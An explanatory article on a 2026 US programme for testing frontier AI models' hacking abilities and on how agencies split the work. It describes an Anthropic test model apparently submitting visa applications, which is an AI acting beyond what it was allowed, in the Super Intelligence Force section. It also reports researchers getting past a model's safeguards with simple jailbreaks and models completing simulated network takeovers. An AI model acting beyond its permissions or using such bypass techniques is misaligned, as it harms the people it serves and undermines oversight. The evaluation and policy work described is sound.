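# Government testing of AI for vulnerabilities in federal networks and critical infrastructure

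## What the testing is for and how it began

On June 2, 2026, President Donald Trump signed Executive Order 14409, the basis of a voluntary United States programme for testing advanced AI models and using them in computer security. Under the programme, federal agencies measure how well the models can hack, and developers may give the government early access to the strongest ones. Government and industry then use such models to look for vulnerabilities in government networks and essential services before attackers find them. Vulnerabilities, also called flaws, are faults in software, hardware or configuration that let someone do what the owner did not allow.

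One programme covers all of this because attack and defence draw on the same skill. A model that can find the one mistake that matters in a large body of code is useful to both attackers and defenders. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) reports that the AI company Anthropic did not explicitly train its new model, Claude Mythos Preview, to hack. The ability came with general gains in coding, reasoning and autonomy, which also made the model better at repairing flaws. A government that wants warning of the next such jump therefore has to watch frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time, as well as specialised hacking tools.

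### Three activities that share a name

People use the phrase "testing AI for vulnerabilities" for three quite different activities.

Some tests measure how well a model can hack. In April 2026 Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body, tested Mythos Preview on a cyber range, a simulated computer network where testers can try attacks without touching real systems. The institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that the simulated attack had 32 steps and would take a human about 20 hours. The model completed the attack in three of ten attempts and averaged 22 steps. Such a test assesses the model and does not change the security of any network. Because this range had no active defenders, the institute could not tell whether the model would get into a well-defended system.

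At other times, testers use the model to search real software or networks for flaws, which someone then has to fix. In June 2026, federal officials discussed having the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), the civilian agency that defends federal networks, scan other agencies' networks with Mythos, according to Washington Technology's *White House discussions are weighing giving CISA Mythos access* (2026).

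The phrase can also mean looking for weaknesses in the AI system itself. Attackers can trick a model into ignoring its instructions, or steal it. A hospital or power company that adopts AI takes on these risks, which the Trump administration acknowledged in its 2025 AI Action Plan, according to Cybersecurity Dive. In a May 2026 letter, members of the House of Representatives wrote that existing federal plans dealt with vulnerabilities in AI systems and should also account for the ordinary software flaws that AI systems discover (Office of Rep. Latta, 2026).

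Under the programme, agencies measure a model's hacking ability to decide whether it is a "covered frontier model", meaning one that the director of the National Security Agency (NSA) has judged to pass a classified threshold. Selected defenders then use the covered models to search for flaws. The programme covers weaknesses in the models themselves only briefly, in the confidentiality and insider-risk conditions attached to the government's early access. Trump dealt with the reliability of the government's own AI mostly in a separate memorandum of June 5, NSPM-11. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) explains that the memorandum requires AI systems in national security work to be "reliable, robust, steerable, and controllable".

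### From flaw to exploit to patch

A flaw usually starts as an ordinary programming mistake, and it can go unnoticed for decades. Mythos Preview found a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system with a reputation for security. It let anyone who could connect to a machine running OpenBSD crash that machine. Specialists call such a flaw a zero-day as long as the program's developers do not know about it.

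An attacker who has found a flaw still needs an exploit to break in, meaning a working method or piece of code that makes use of the flaw. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), a review of the public evidence by a research group that tracks AI progress, distinguishes finding flaws from exploiting them. Finding one might mean noticing a line of code that could corrupt a computer's memory, while exploiting it means working out the exact input that corrupts the memory in a way that lets the attacker run their own programs. The difficulty of exploitation used to be a protection. Claude Opus 4.6, an earlier Anthropic model, could find flaws in the Firefox browser but turned them into working exploits only twice in several hundred attempts. When Carlini and colleagues repeated the experiment with Mythos Preview, they got 181 working exploits.

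Repair is slower. The finder tells the developers privately, the developers write a patch (a change to the software that removes the flaw), and users install it. By custom, the finder keeps the details private for 90 days, or until about 45 days after a patch appears if that comes sooner. Once the patch is out, the flaw is called an N-day, meaning it is known but still open on every machine whose owner has not installed the update. Attackers can study the patch to learn what it repaired, then exploit the flaw on machines before their owners install the patch.

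So far, AI has sped up finding flaws far more than fixing them. According to Anthropic's update *Project Glasswing* (2026), by May 22 the company had reported an estimated 530 serious flaws to the maintainers of open-source software, the often unpaid people who look after freely shared code. Seventy-five had been patched. Anthropic expected more patches because most of the 90-day disclosure periods were still running, and it had probably missed some that were released without public notice. But several maintainers said they were badly short of capacity, and some had asked the company to slow down. Industrial equipment is even harder to fix. Chris Grove of the security firm Nozomi Networks told Axios in *Funding cuts, political battles muddy Trump's response to Mythos* (2026) that patching the control devices on a cargo ship or a cell tower is not as easy as running a software update.

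Carlini and colleagues expect defenders to have the advantage eventually. They cite the precedent of the fuzzer, a tool that feeds a program millions of random inputs to see what makes it crash. Fuzzers worried people at first because attackers could use them too, but they are now a standard part of defence. The analogy is imperfect because a person still has to turn a fuzzer's crashes into an exploit, a step that Mythos Preview automated. The researchers also concede that attackers could gain in the short term if AI companies release such models carelessly. In May 2026, Google announced that it had caught criminals using a zero-day exploit that it believed AI had discovered and developed. Google had not seen this before, according to ThreatBeat's *Cyber Briefing* (2026), which cited Politico.

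### Whose systems

The programme covers the government's own computers and critical infrastructure, which means systems such as power, water, banks and hospitals whose failure would seriously harm security, the economy or public health. Private companies run most of this infrastructure in the United States, so a federal official who learns of a flaw in a bank's software generally cannot fix it. The House members asked whether existing law would be adequate in an emergency that required patching a system without its owner's consent. The order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) in the Federal Register, provides for "voluntary collaboration" with operators and gives rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities as examples. These are small operators with few or no security staff.

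Government computers fall into four groups, and the federal government has different powers over each. By law, national security systems are those that agencies use for intelligence, code-breaking, military command or weapons, and those that handle classified information. Routine payroll and personnel systems do not count. Military systems overlap with national security systems but also include much everyday office computing at the Defense Department, now also called the Department of War. Civilian federal systems are those of the remaining agencies, and CISA can issue binding directives for them. Those directives do not cover state and local systems; federal agencies can offer a city's water department tools and advice, but the city can decline them.

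### April to June 2026

Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on April 7 but did not release it to the public. Through *Project Glasswing* (2026), it gave the model to a group of large firms, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and JPMorganChase, and to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain important software. Anthropic offered them up to $100 million of free usage to find and repair flaws in their own systems before other developers had a comparable model. It reported that the model had already found thousands of serious zero-days, including some in every major operating system and web browser.

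Outsiders could check little of this at the time, because more than 99 percent of the flaws were still unpatched and Anthropic was withholding the details. Later checks supported most of it. Reviewers, nearly all from independent security firms, examined 1,752 open-source flaws that the model had rated high or critical. They found that 90.6 percent were real and 62.4 percent were as serious as rated. Epoch AI concluded in June that Mythos Preview was a clear leap in building exploits, about seven months ahead of trend. It was less sure of a leap in finding flaws, because spending on the search had surged at the same time as the findings. In curl, a widely used and heavily audited piece of software, the model found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms.

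Officials in Washington were worried before the public announcement. About a week earlier, Vice President JD Vance and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent questioned the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI, Alphabet, Microsoft and two security firms about AI and cyberattacks, according to Reuters' *Vance, Bessent questioned tech giants on AI security before Anthropic's Mythos release* (2026). The Wall Street Journal's *How Anthropic’s Mythos threw the White House AI strategy into chaos* reports that on an April call, possibly the same one, Vance warned that the new models could lead to attacks on small-town banks, hospitals and water plants that local governments could not handle. On April 7, the day of the announcement, Bessent and Federal Reserve chair Jerome Powell called bank chiefs to the Treasury to make sure they were taking precautions, according to Bloomberg Government's *Bessent Urgently Summons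 Bank CEOs Over Anthropic’s New AI* (2026).

The White House put National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross, who coordinates federal cybersecurity policy, in charge of the response. Administration officials asked Anthropic to hold off on giving Mythos to more companies. Cairncross also led a task force to find weak points in power grids, telecommunications and other essential systems before models of this kind spread. Its members ran technical assessments and tabletop exercises, in which participants talk through an imagined attack, and looked for single points of failure. Little about this work is public. The details come from Tech & Business' *White House Races to Identify Critical Infrastructure Vulnerabilities*, a summary of another Journal report, and officials named no targets or timetable. A writer for Lawfare doubted that Cairncross's office was driving the response. CyberScoop reported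 that Cairncross has argued AI created no new problems and only "dragged to the surface" decades of neglect.

Meanwhile the administration was arguing over an executive order. On May 6 Kevin Hassett, the president's chief economic adviser, compared the review of new models to the Food and Drug Administration's approval of drugs, which alarmed some of the administration's allies in the technology industry. On May 13 Axios' *Scoop* (2026) attributed the delay to disagreement over how aggressive the rules should be and to Trump's coming trip to China. The same day, 35 House members from both parties sent their letter to Cairncross, asking for a plan to handle the flood of AI-discovered flaws and a voluntary scheme of early access for vetted defenders. The order included both ideas, but it gave the Treasury the job of coordinating repairs, which the House members had wanted CISA to lead.

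The draft order leaked in May, and Gizmodo printed it in full in *Here's the Executive Order on AI That Gave Trump Cold Feet*. Developers could choose to let the government examine a covered model for up to 90 days before releasing it to other trusted partners, the organisations picked to use it ahead of general release. The draft ruled out any mandatory licence or permit, so it did not resemble drug approval. Most of the text concerned the government's own defences. The voluntary part was not entirely new, since the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) already had agreements with leading developers to test models before release. In *AI Governance by Phone Call*, Frazier and Rozenshtein (2026) judged the draft about as modest as a serious federal response could be.

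Trump was to sign the order on May 21, but the White House called off the ceremony about three hours beforehand, when some company executives were already on their way to Washington. David Sacks, a venture capitalist who had been Trump's AI adviser until March, had telephoned the president to object. He reportedly argued that the companies were already cooperating, that reviews would slow them down and help China, and that a voluntary system could become compulsory. Elon Musk and Mark Zuckerberg also lobbied against the order, while Anthropic and OpenAI had indicated that they favoured it, according to Fortune's *Tech billionaires convince Trump to back off AI executive order* (2026). Gizmodo cited a Politico report that gave another reason for the cancellation, which was that the top chief executives could not attend. Trump told reporters that he "didn't like certain aspects" of the text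 and that it "could have been a blocker", as The Washington Times (2026) reported.

Twelve days later, the president privately signed a nearly identical order. The lobbying firm BGR compared the two versions in *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026) and found two notable differences. The government's window was cut from 90 days to 30 (some in the industry had wanted 14), and the Secretary of Commerce was added to the officials to consult. BGR's Sean Cooksey, a former counsel to Vance, called the result a minor win for the industry but thought later compulsion was as much a concern as before. The rejected draft also contained the clause against licensing, so that clause cannot have changed the president's mind.

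The order gives agencies four tasks. The first is to harden government systems against attack and help state, local and private operators do the same. The second is to form a clearinghouse, which the White House (2026) later named Gold Eagle, to collect and check reported flaws and coordinate their repair. The third is to produce a classified benchmark for deciding which models count as covered frontier models, and the fourth is to produce an early-access framework that lets developers share those models with the government and trusted partners before general release. Trump gave the agencies 30 days to start hardening systems and form the clearinghouse, and until August 1 to produce the benchmark and the framework.

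## Which agencies run the programme

Several agencies share responsibility for the programme. The NSA decides how capable a model must be to count as covered, the Treasury leads the work on reported flaws, and CISA looks after civilian networks and helps outside operators. White House officials coordinate their work. In October 2026 Trump added another body, the Super Intelligence Force, chaired by the director of national intelligence. CISA's absence from the announced members intensified an argument that began in the spring over whether an intelligence agency or a civilian one should lead.

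### Duties under the order

The order's text on the White House website divides the work as follows.

| Task | Who leads | Whom they must involve | Due in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defend national security systems | Committee on National Security Systems | No one named | July 2 |
| Defend military systems | Secretary of War | No one named | July 2 |
| Issue directives for civilian agencies; widen access to defensive tools | Homeland Security, through CISA | Office of Management and Budget, national security adviser, National Cyber Director | July 2 |
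| Form the clearinghouse | Treasury | National Cyber Director, NSA, CISA | July 2 |
| Look for grant money for AI that detects vulnerabilities | Office of Management and Budget | National Cyber Director, CISA | July 2 |
| Hire more cybersecurity specialists | Office of Personnel Management | No one named | August 1 |
| Build the classified benchmark and the early-access framework | Treasury, NSA and CISA together | White House chief of staff (through the National Cyber Director), president's science adviser, National Institute of Standards and Technology | August 1 |
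| Determine what counts as a covered frontier model | NSA director | National Cyber Director, science adviser, CISA director, others in the Department of War as appropriate | No date |

The last row matters most to developers. Read strictly, the text makes the NSA director responsible for setting the threshold but does not specify who applies it to a particular model. Horizon's *Who's doing what on AI security in the US government?*, a June 2026 guide from an organisation that places specialists in federal offices, interprets the text to mean that the director also decides on each model. Either way, the director must consult the other officials but does not need their agreement.

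The Treasury helps to build the benchmark but is not on the list for the determination. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department's measurement agency and the parent of CAISI, has a say in how the government measures models. But it is not on the list either, so it has no guaranteed role in setting the threshold.

National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross must be involved in five of the eight tasks but leads none. His office reportedly wrote much of the order, according to Horizon, but it has only a few dozen staff and had recently lost some who worked on AI. The chief of staff, Susie Wiles, also has a role in the benchmark and framework work. She reportedly pushed for the voluntary approach in the order Trump eventually signed.

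CISA's directives bind civilian agencies, but elsewhere it can only make security tools easier to get, including covered frontier models "where appropriate". The order provides no new money, so agencies must work within what Congress has appropriated, and the budget office must check whether existing grants have funds to spare.

The Treasury's role was surprising because, although it has long helped banks with security, it was not a major force in AI policy before Mythos. *New Light-Touch Trump AI Cyber Executive Order*, an analysis by the Washington think tank CSIS, explains the role by citing the weight the administration puts on protecting finance and Bessent's own activity in the preceding months. There had also been a turf fight. *Scott Bessent has been raising the alarm on AI policy* (Cai, Sakellariadis and colleagues, 2026) reported that Bessent thought a top White House cyber official,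 apparently Cairncross, was moving too slowly.

The clearinghouse needed the cooperation of companies and infrastructure operators, and one source told Axios that they trusted Bessent as "a sober actor" (*Inside the White House's AI power center*, 2026). Amazon took its worries about safety at Anthropic to Bessent, the Treasury secretary, although he did not directly oversee AI testing.

CSIS questioned the arrangement because Defense and Homeland Security, which have most of the government's cyber expertise, only consult. That fairly describes the clearinghouse, but the NSA and CISA share the lead with the Treasury on the benchmark and the access framework. By July the White House was also presenting the clearinghouse as a joint effort, naming CISA alongside the Treasury. In June it was still unclear which Treasury office would do the work. Horizon thought the most likely candidates were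 the office that shares threat information with banks, the department's central AI office and its chief information officer.

### Testing before the order

Federal testing of frontier models developed in the Commerce Department, a civilian agency. In August 2024, NIST's AI Safety Institute signed agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic that gave it access to their major new models before and after public release. The voluntary agreements also covered joint research on measuring and reducing risks.

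That November the institute set up a taskforce called TRAINS, short for Testing Risks of AI for National Security. It brought in the Defense Department, the Energy Department and its national laboratories, Homeland Security and the National Institutes of Health, so that people who knew about weapons, disease or hacking could help test models in their own fields. The institute chaired the taskforce, and the NSA and CISA were both members. The 2026 order roughly reverses these roles, with the NSA director making the determination and NIST advising on the method.

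The Commerce Department renamed the institute CAISI in June 2025, but the testing continued. CAISI kept a mandate to lead evaluations of AI capabilities that affect national security, including hacking and biology, and it has tested both American models and Chinese ones such as DeepSeek V4. On May 5, 2026, four weeks before Trump signed the order, the civilian office added agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, which gave it working arrangements with five of the leading developers.

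Some observers were surprised that the order made so little use of CAISI. Horizon described CAISI's future as "very much an open question", citing reports and speculation that some of its evaluation work might move to the NSA. OpenAI and others in the industry publicly lobbied for CAISI to keep that work and get a more central role. The Commerce Department regained influence within weeks, when it used export controls to restrict foreign access to a frontier model. But the department's Bureau of Industry and Security, a separate office from CAISI, handles export controls, so this did little to settle who should do the testing.

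### The NSA's part

The NSA collects foreign communications and protects the government's most sensitive networks. Its director, General Joshua Rudd, decides which models are dangerous enough for the programme to cover. He is also national manager for the security of classified and military networks and commander of US Cyber Command, which directs the military's operations in cyberspace, including attacks on foreign systems.

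Most of the NSA's work with AI companies runs through its AI Security Center, which already helps CAISI with evaluations. The center belongs to the Cybersecurity Collaboration Center, the part of the agency that works with defence contractors and other firms. Trump's June 5 memorandum on national security AI directed the AI Security Center to form partnerships with willing companies to protect their technology. The partnerships are meant partly to guard against distillation, in which a rival trains its own model on a stronger model's answers to copy some of its ability cheaply. As a partner, the center might stage mock attacks with a company, help vet its staff or advise on securing its data centers.

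A separate NSA and Cyber Command task force, which officials announced internally, has a narrower job. Horizon, citing press reports, says it is studying how to use leading commercial models safely on the most highly classified systems. Its findings could affect the programme, because an agency has to get a commercial model onto a secret network before it can use the model to search that network for flaws.

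By late August the NSA's ambitions had grown, or at least become public. *NSA wants access to 'all' AI models, top official says* (DiMolfetta, 2026) attributes the statement to the agency's deputy director, who did not say which companies were taking part in the voluntary testing. "All" goes well beyond the covered models that the order invites developers to share. There is a practical reason to want more, since nobody can tell that a model falls below the threshold without testing it. The order lets developers submit models still under development for that purpose but does not require them to.

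### CISA's shrinking capacity

The order gives CISA more work than any other civilian agency. But CISA has lost roughly a third of its workforce under Trump through layoffs and departures, according to *Who's Going to Protect America's Infrastructure After Trump Gutted CISA?* (McKay, November 19, 2026). The administration asked Congress to cut the agency's budget by $495 million, and Congress settled on a cut of about $300 million. For fiscal year 2027, the White House has proposed about $2.49 billion, $386 million less than in 2025. Congress has yet to decide, and temporary government funding runs out on December 11.

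The reason is partly political. Trump fired CISA's first director, Chris Krebs, in 2020 for publicly vouching for the security of that year's election, and Republicans later accused the agency of policing speech.

In late August CISA stopped offering six kinds of free security assessment to infrastructure operators, whom the programme is supposed to help. The agency said it was removing duplicate services, though it was also short of staff and money. James A. Lewis, a researcher who helped shape earlier federal cyber policy, told McKay about water utilities with a dozen employees, one of whom does cybersecurity in his spare time. Such a utility cannot do much with a list of flaws unless someone helps it act on them. Lewis said that CISA was no longer functional.

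That is one critic's judgement, and the agency disputes the general picture. Its acting director, Nick Andersen, said in the autumn that it would soon gain hundreds of new workers. Emerson Brooking of the Atlantic Council, a think tank, doubted that the hiring would last while the administration was proposing deeper cuts. Trump has nominated Michael LoSapio, the chief information security officer of the software company Palantir, as permanent director, and his Senate hearing was set for November 19.

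### The Super Intelligence Force

On October 4, 2026, President Trump announced a task force to coordinate the government's dealings with AI companies, infrastructure operators and civil society groups. Its title uses "super intelligence", his preferred name for AI in general, so the group's work is not limited to hypothetical future machines. The previous week, the heads of several AI companies had signed a voluntary accord at the White House that in effect left the industry to regulate itself.

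Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, leads the force. Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026) lists three colleagues: Andrew Ferguson, chairman of the Federal Trade Commission; Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer; and Scott Kupor, director of the Office of Personnel Management. They report to Trump and Wiles. Carter (2026), in *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton*, adds Vance and Bessent to the members. Of the three departments that share the lead on the benchmark, the Pentagon is represented by Michael and the Treasury by Bessent, but none of the six members named comes from Homeland Security.

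The force formally adopted its charter at its first official meeting on October 15. That gave it 120 days, until mid-February 2027, to settle how the government should handle the technology. According to *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026), the members commissioned a report from the president's science advisers on three areas of risk, one of which is cybersecurity and critical infrastructure. Clayton and Cairncross will run a working group on the accord. Michael will build a system for AI companies to give the government early warning of breaches, hacks and jailbreaks (tricks that make a model ignore its safeguards).

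The force's first case concerned an Anthropic test model that had submitted visa applications. The force's leaders warned companies that they would not tolerate late notification or a failure to fix problems. It is less clear what they could do about either, because the meeting did not discuss new laws or rules. Gold (2026), in *The national intelligence chief steering AI*, found that the group was concentrating on existing law and reported that Clayton was viewed mostly favourably in Washington.

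CISA's absence drew criticism within a day of the announcement. Geller (2026) wrote in *White House AI task force faces expertise, partnership challenges* that the agency was "nowhere to be seen". Little had changed a month later, when experts quoted in *As the White House touts its AI task force* (Geller, 2026) thought the force could stumble with infrastructure operators if CISA was not involved. The force has promised to reach out to those operators, and CISA coordinates security advice across all 16 sectors that the government classes as critical infrastructure. CISA is the agency a water company would normally call, but it is not on the list of members. It may be contributing out of public view, and it keeps every duty that the June order gave it.

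### Intelligence agency or civilian lead

Supporters of the NSA's role can point first to its technical cyber talent, which is among the deepest in the government. Judging whether a model's exploit would work against a defended network takes people who know such attacks well. The agency also knows things about hostile states' capabilities that civilian testers may not, because much of that information is classified. A sensible threshold depends partly on those capabilities, since a model that only matches the states' existing tools adds less danger than one that exceeds them.

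Neither point requires the NSA to be in charge. On TRAINS its specialists worked under a civilian chair, and they still help CAISI with evaluations. Civilian staff can hold security clearances. Giving the NSA the decision also creates a conflict of interest, because an agency that spies through flaws in foreign systems may want to keep some flaws secret. A developer that hands over an unreleased model has to trust that the government will use it only as agreed. The order calls for conditions on use and disclosure but leaves the details to the framework.

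Openness is the best argument for civilian testers. Britain's civilian AI Security Institute published its results for Mythos Preview along with the limits of the test, so outsiders could judge them. Trump's order classifies the American benchmarking process, and moving it to CAISI would not change that. There is a case for secrecy, because a detailed account of the tests could help an attacker or let a developer train a model to pass them. The British example suggests that a government can keep those details secret and still publish the scores.

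The argument about companies' trust is harder to judge. OpenAI and others have said they want a civilian agency to do the evaluations. Yet OpenAI and Anthropic both favoured the May draft, which was nearly identical to the order Trump signed, so they evidently accepted the NSA's role. Participation figures would help settle this, but the NSA has not named the companies taking part.

The civilian side has a much stronger case on ties with operators. Brooking, who worked on cyber policy at the Defense Department, told McKay that many people wrongly believed the military was responsible for defending all American networks. That work fell to CISA. CISA is now less able to do it well, and the Treasury has filled some of the gap, but the Treasury's relationships are mainly with banks, and it has no comparable history with hospitals or water plants. Since CISA's decline does not give the NSA closer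 ties to operators such as rural utilities, it is a reason to rebuild CISA or find another civilian agency with the right contacts.

The order's split between the two kinds of agency is therefore more sensible than either side's complaints suggest. The NSA is well placed to set a threshold but not to help a small hospital, and the order mostly divides the work that way. Its weaker points are that CISA is short of staff and that CAISI has no say in the determination, even though it has tested models with their developers for nearly two years.

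The Energy Department's national laboratories are a possible compromise. They have a large scientific workforce, facilities for classified work and experience evaluating models, and they answer to a civilian department. In mid-2025, when CAISI's future was also in doubt, the president's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, named the Energy Department as one place that could evaluate whether AI helps people make chemical, biological or nuclear weapons. Horizon thinks the laboratories could take on more testing if CAISI's role shrinks, but the June order gives them no task.

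## How a model's hacking ability is measured

Before the NSA director can decide whether a model passes the threshold, testers have to measure how well it hacks. They mainly use five kinds of test, which range in realism from written questions to attacks on whole simulated networks. The more realistic tests take longer to build, and their results are harder to interpret.

### From written questions to whole attacks

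The simplest test is a quiz on computer security. The model answers questions, often multiple-choice, and scores a point for each correct answer. Quizzes are easy to run and a computer can mark them, but they only measure knowledge. A model may describe an attack correctly and still be unable to carry it out. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) began with chat-based tests in 2023 and moved to harder ones as models improved.

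In a capture-the-flag puzzle, testers give the model a small target, such as a website or a program, with a secret string of text (the flag) hidden inside. The model succeeds if it breaks in and returns the string. AISI has 95 of these puzzles at four levels of difficulty, covering skills such as cryptography and reverse engineering (working out what a program does without its source code). No model could finish an expert-level puzzle before April 2025. A year later, Mythos Preview solved them 73 percent of the time. In a later comparison, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 71.4 percent and Mythos Preview 68.6 percent, a gap within the margin of error, according to ProPakistani's *GPT 5.5 Reportedly Ahead of Anthropic’s Hyped Up Mythos in Cybersecurity Test* (2026). GPT-5.5 solved one difficult puzzle in under 11 minutes for $1.73.

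Every puzzle is designed to have a solution, and most need only a few skills. A real intruder does not know whether there is a way in, and may have to take dozens of steps across many machines.

Other tests use known flaws in real software. ExploitBench, a public benchmark from Carnegie Mellon University, uses 41 flaws in V8, the part of Google's Chrome browser that runs the code in web pages. The model is given a flaw, so it does not have to search for one, and must build an exploit for it. Testers record how far it gets, from reaching the faulty code, to crashing the program, to reading and changing the program's memory at will, to running any code the attacker chooses. UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) describes this design.

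Public tests of this kind also become less useful over time. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 100 percent on ExploitBench but only 39 percent on a version rebuilt with flaws from the previous three months, according to noze's *GPT-6 Astra*. The model may have seen the older flaws, or explanations of them, in its training data. The newer flaws may also be harder, and the two scores are not enough to distinguish between these explanations. Either way, the perfect score greatly overstated how well the model would do on new flaws.

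To test discovery, testers give the model current software and ask it to find unknown flaws. Defenders want this ability most, but there is no answer key, so people have to check each result. noze's *GLM-5.3* (2026) cites a search for new flaws by the CyberGym team, which built another benchmark of that name. The search produced 759 crashes, from which manual checking confirmed nine new flaws. Nobody knows how many flaws the software contains, so even a model whose reports are all correct may have missed most of them.

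The testing company Irregular counts how many challenges a model solves in FrontierCyber, a set of 226 challenges on real systems that it groups by predicted difficulty. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that GPT-6 Astra solved 86 of them and the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol solved 34.

On a cyber range, the model attacks a whole network. The Last Ones, the range AISI used for its April test of Mythos Preview, has about 20 machines in four sub-networks. The model starts with a connection to the network, and testers count how many of the 32 steps to a full takeover it completes. It has to plan, keep track of what it has learned and recover from dead ends.

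A failure on a range is hard to interpret. The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago* points out that the model may lack hacking skill or may be unable to keep a plan going through a long attack. In April, Mythos Preview failed Cooling Tower, AISI's range with simulated industrial controls, but it got stuck among the ordinary office computers, so the result revealed little about its skill with industrial equipment. Success is also hard to interpret, because most ranges lack active defenders and the model isn't penalized for setting off alarms.

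The consulting firm Booz Allen has tested models on industrial equipment in an isolated laboratory, which matters for power and water companies. Townsend (2026) reported in *AI Agents Navigate Unfamiliar OT Systems and Move Equipment in Minutes* that the models met every objective in eight scenarios and moved physical equipment. In one case, they got from the edge of the network to the industrial controls in just over 16 minutes.

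### Why one model can have several scores

A language model on its own only produces text, so to hack anything it needs a harness, the software that runs its commands, shows it the results and gives it tools. A poor harness can make a capable model fail. AISI thinks its tests may slightly underestimate open-weight models, whose files anyone can download, because it did not tune the set-up for them.

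A model's score also depends on its computing budget, which testers usually measure in tokens, the short pieces of text that a model reads and writes. AISI allowed 100 million tokens for each attempt at The Last Ones, and Mythos Preview was still making progress as it approached the limit. The institute expected a larger budget to bring better results, so the model's score applies to a budget of 100 million tokens.

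A model's score also depends on how many attempts it gets. Irregular found that GLM-5.3, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai, completed three of 13 attack scenarios "at least once", according to AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026). The share of scenarios completed at least once can differ greatly from the average success rate.

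Suppose a model has a 5 percent chance of breaking into a target on each attempt. The chance that fifty independent attempts all fail is 0.95^50, or about 8 percent, so the chance that at least one succeeds is about 92 percent. An attacker who keeps trying until one works will need 20 attempts on average (1 divided by 0.05). At $20 an attempt, the first success will cost $400 on average.

The calculation is correct only if the attempts are independent, which they may not be. If the model always breaks into one of twenty targets and never into the other nineteen, its average success rate is still 5 percent, but repeated attempts don't improve its results. Repeated attempts may also be detected. Fifty clumsy attempts on a bank's network would probably alert the bank, although attackers can try an exploit on their own copy of a program as often as they like.

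Setting a threshold on average success alone is therefore risky. If an agency set it at 50 percent, the model in the example would fall far below the threshold, even though it could produce a successful attack for about $400. A threshold based on the expected cost of a success would catch that model. But that cost depends on computing prices, so a model could cross the threshold after its release without any change in its abilities.

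Small tests can also miss a model's ability. A model with a 5 percent chance of success per attempt will fail ten times in a row about 60 percent of the time. Even a model with a 25 percent chance will do so in about one in 18 ten-attempt tests. Ten straight failures are therefore weak evidence that a model is safe. A usable threshold has to specify a harness, a budget and a number of attempts, or two competent testers could put the same model on opposite sides of it.

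Safeguards can change the result more than any of these. Companies train public models to refuse harmful requests and add filters. Testers measure what the model can do with these safeguards off, and what an ordinary user can get from it with them on. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* reports that GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5 percent of requests in the company's tests of cyber jailbreaks, compared with 59 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol.

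For open-weight models, the score without safeguards is more useful because users can alter the model. With some models, they hardly need to. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) used simple techniques to get past GLM-5.3's safeguards between 64 and 100 percent of the time in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*. They work for Anthropic, a competitor of GLM-5.3's developer, Z.ai, and reported that the same attacks failed against Anthropic's own safeguarded models.

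### British range tests in 2026

AISI has published the most informative series of government results. The table gives the number of times each model completed a range.

| Reported in 2026 | Range | Model | Completed attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| April | The Last Ones | Claude Mythos Preview | 3 of 10 |
| May | The Last Ones | GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 |
| May | The Last Ones | Newer version of Mythos Preview | 6 of 10 |
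| May | Cooling Tower | Newer version of Mythos Preview | 3 of 10 |
| July | The Last Ones | Kimi K3 | 1 of 10 |
| December | Zero Energy | GPT-5.6 Sol | None |
| December | Zero Energy | GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 |
| December | Zero Energy | GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 |

In the May results, GPT-5.5 was the second model to complete one of AISI's long attack simulations. The institute took this as a sign that the recent gains were not confined to one family of models, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*. The newer Mythos Preview was the first model to complete Cooling Tower, a simulated seven-step attack on industrial controls. AISI could not tell how models would perform against defended company networks, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*.

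The institute then built harder ranges. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy*, published on December 1, 2026, describes the hardest so far. Zero Energy imitates the network of a company that does sensitive commercial research. Unlike earlier ranges, it has no deliberate weakness for the model to find. AISI built it with the security firm SpecterOps, and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre helped review its design.

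The network has separate systems of accounts and permissions for corporate, management and research computers. Its protections include single sign-on, a dedicated workstation for administrators and software that watches each machine for attacks. The models started with a connection to the network but no login, and had to gain administrative control of the research section's Windows computers. The testers gave them no help beyond stating that goal, according to Zorz (2026) in *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range*.

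GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in 11, and an unrelated technical fault cut the twelfth short. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours, used 73.1 million tokens and cost $168, while its predecessor's took 42.6 hours and cost $429. *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reported that the fastest run took five hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. Twelve successes in a row are fairly strong evidence of reliability, because a model that succeeded 75 percent of the time would complete all 12 runs in only about 3 percent of such sets.

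The models designed experiments to test their hypotheses about the protected services and built or repaired their own tools, which AISI had not seen models do on its ranges before. Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, said officials had not expected any model to solve the range until 2027 (Geo News, *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test*, 2026).

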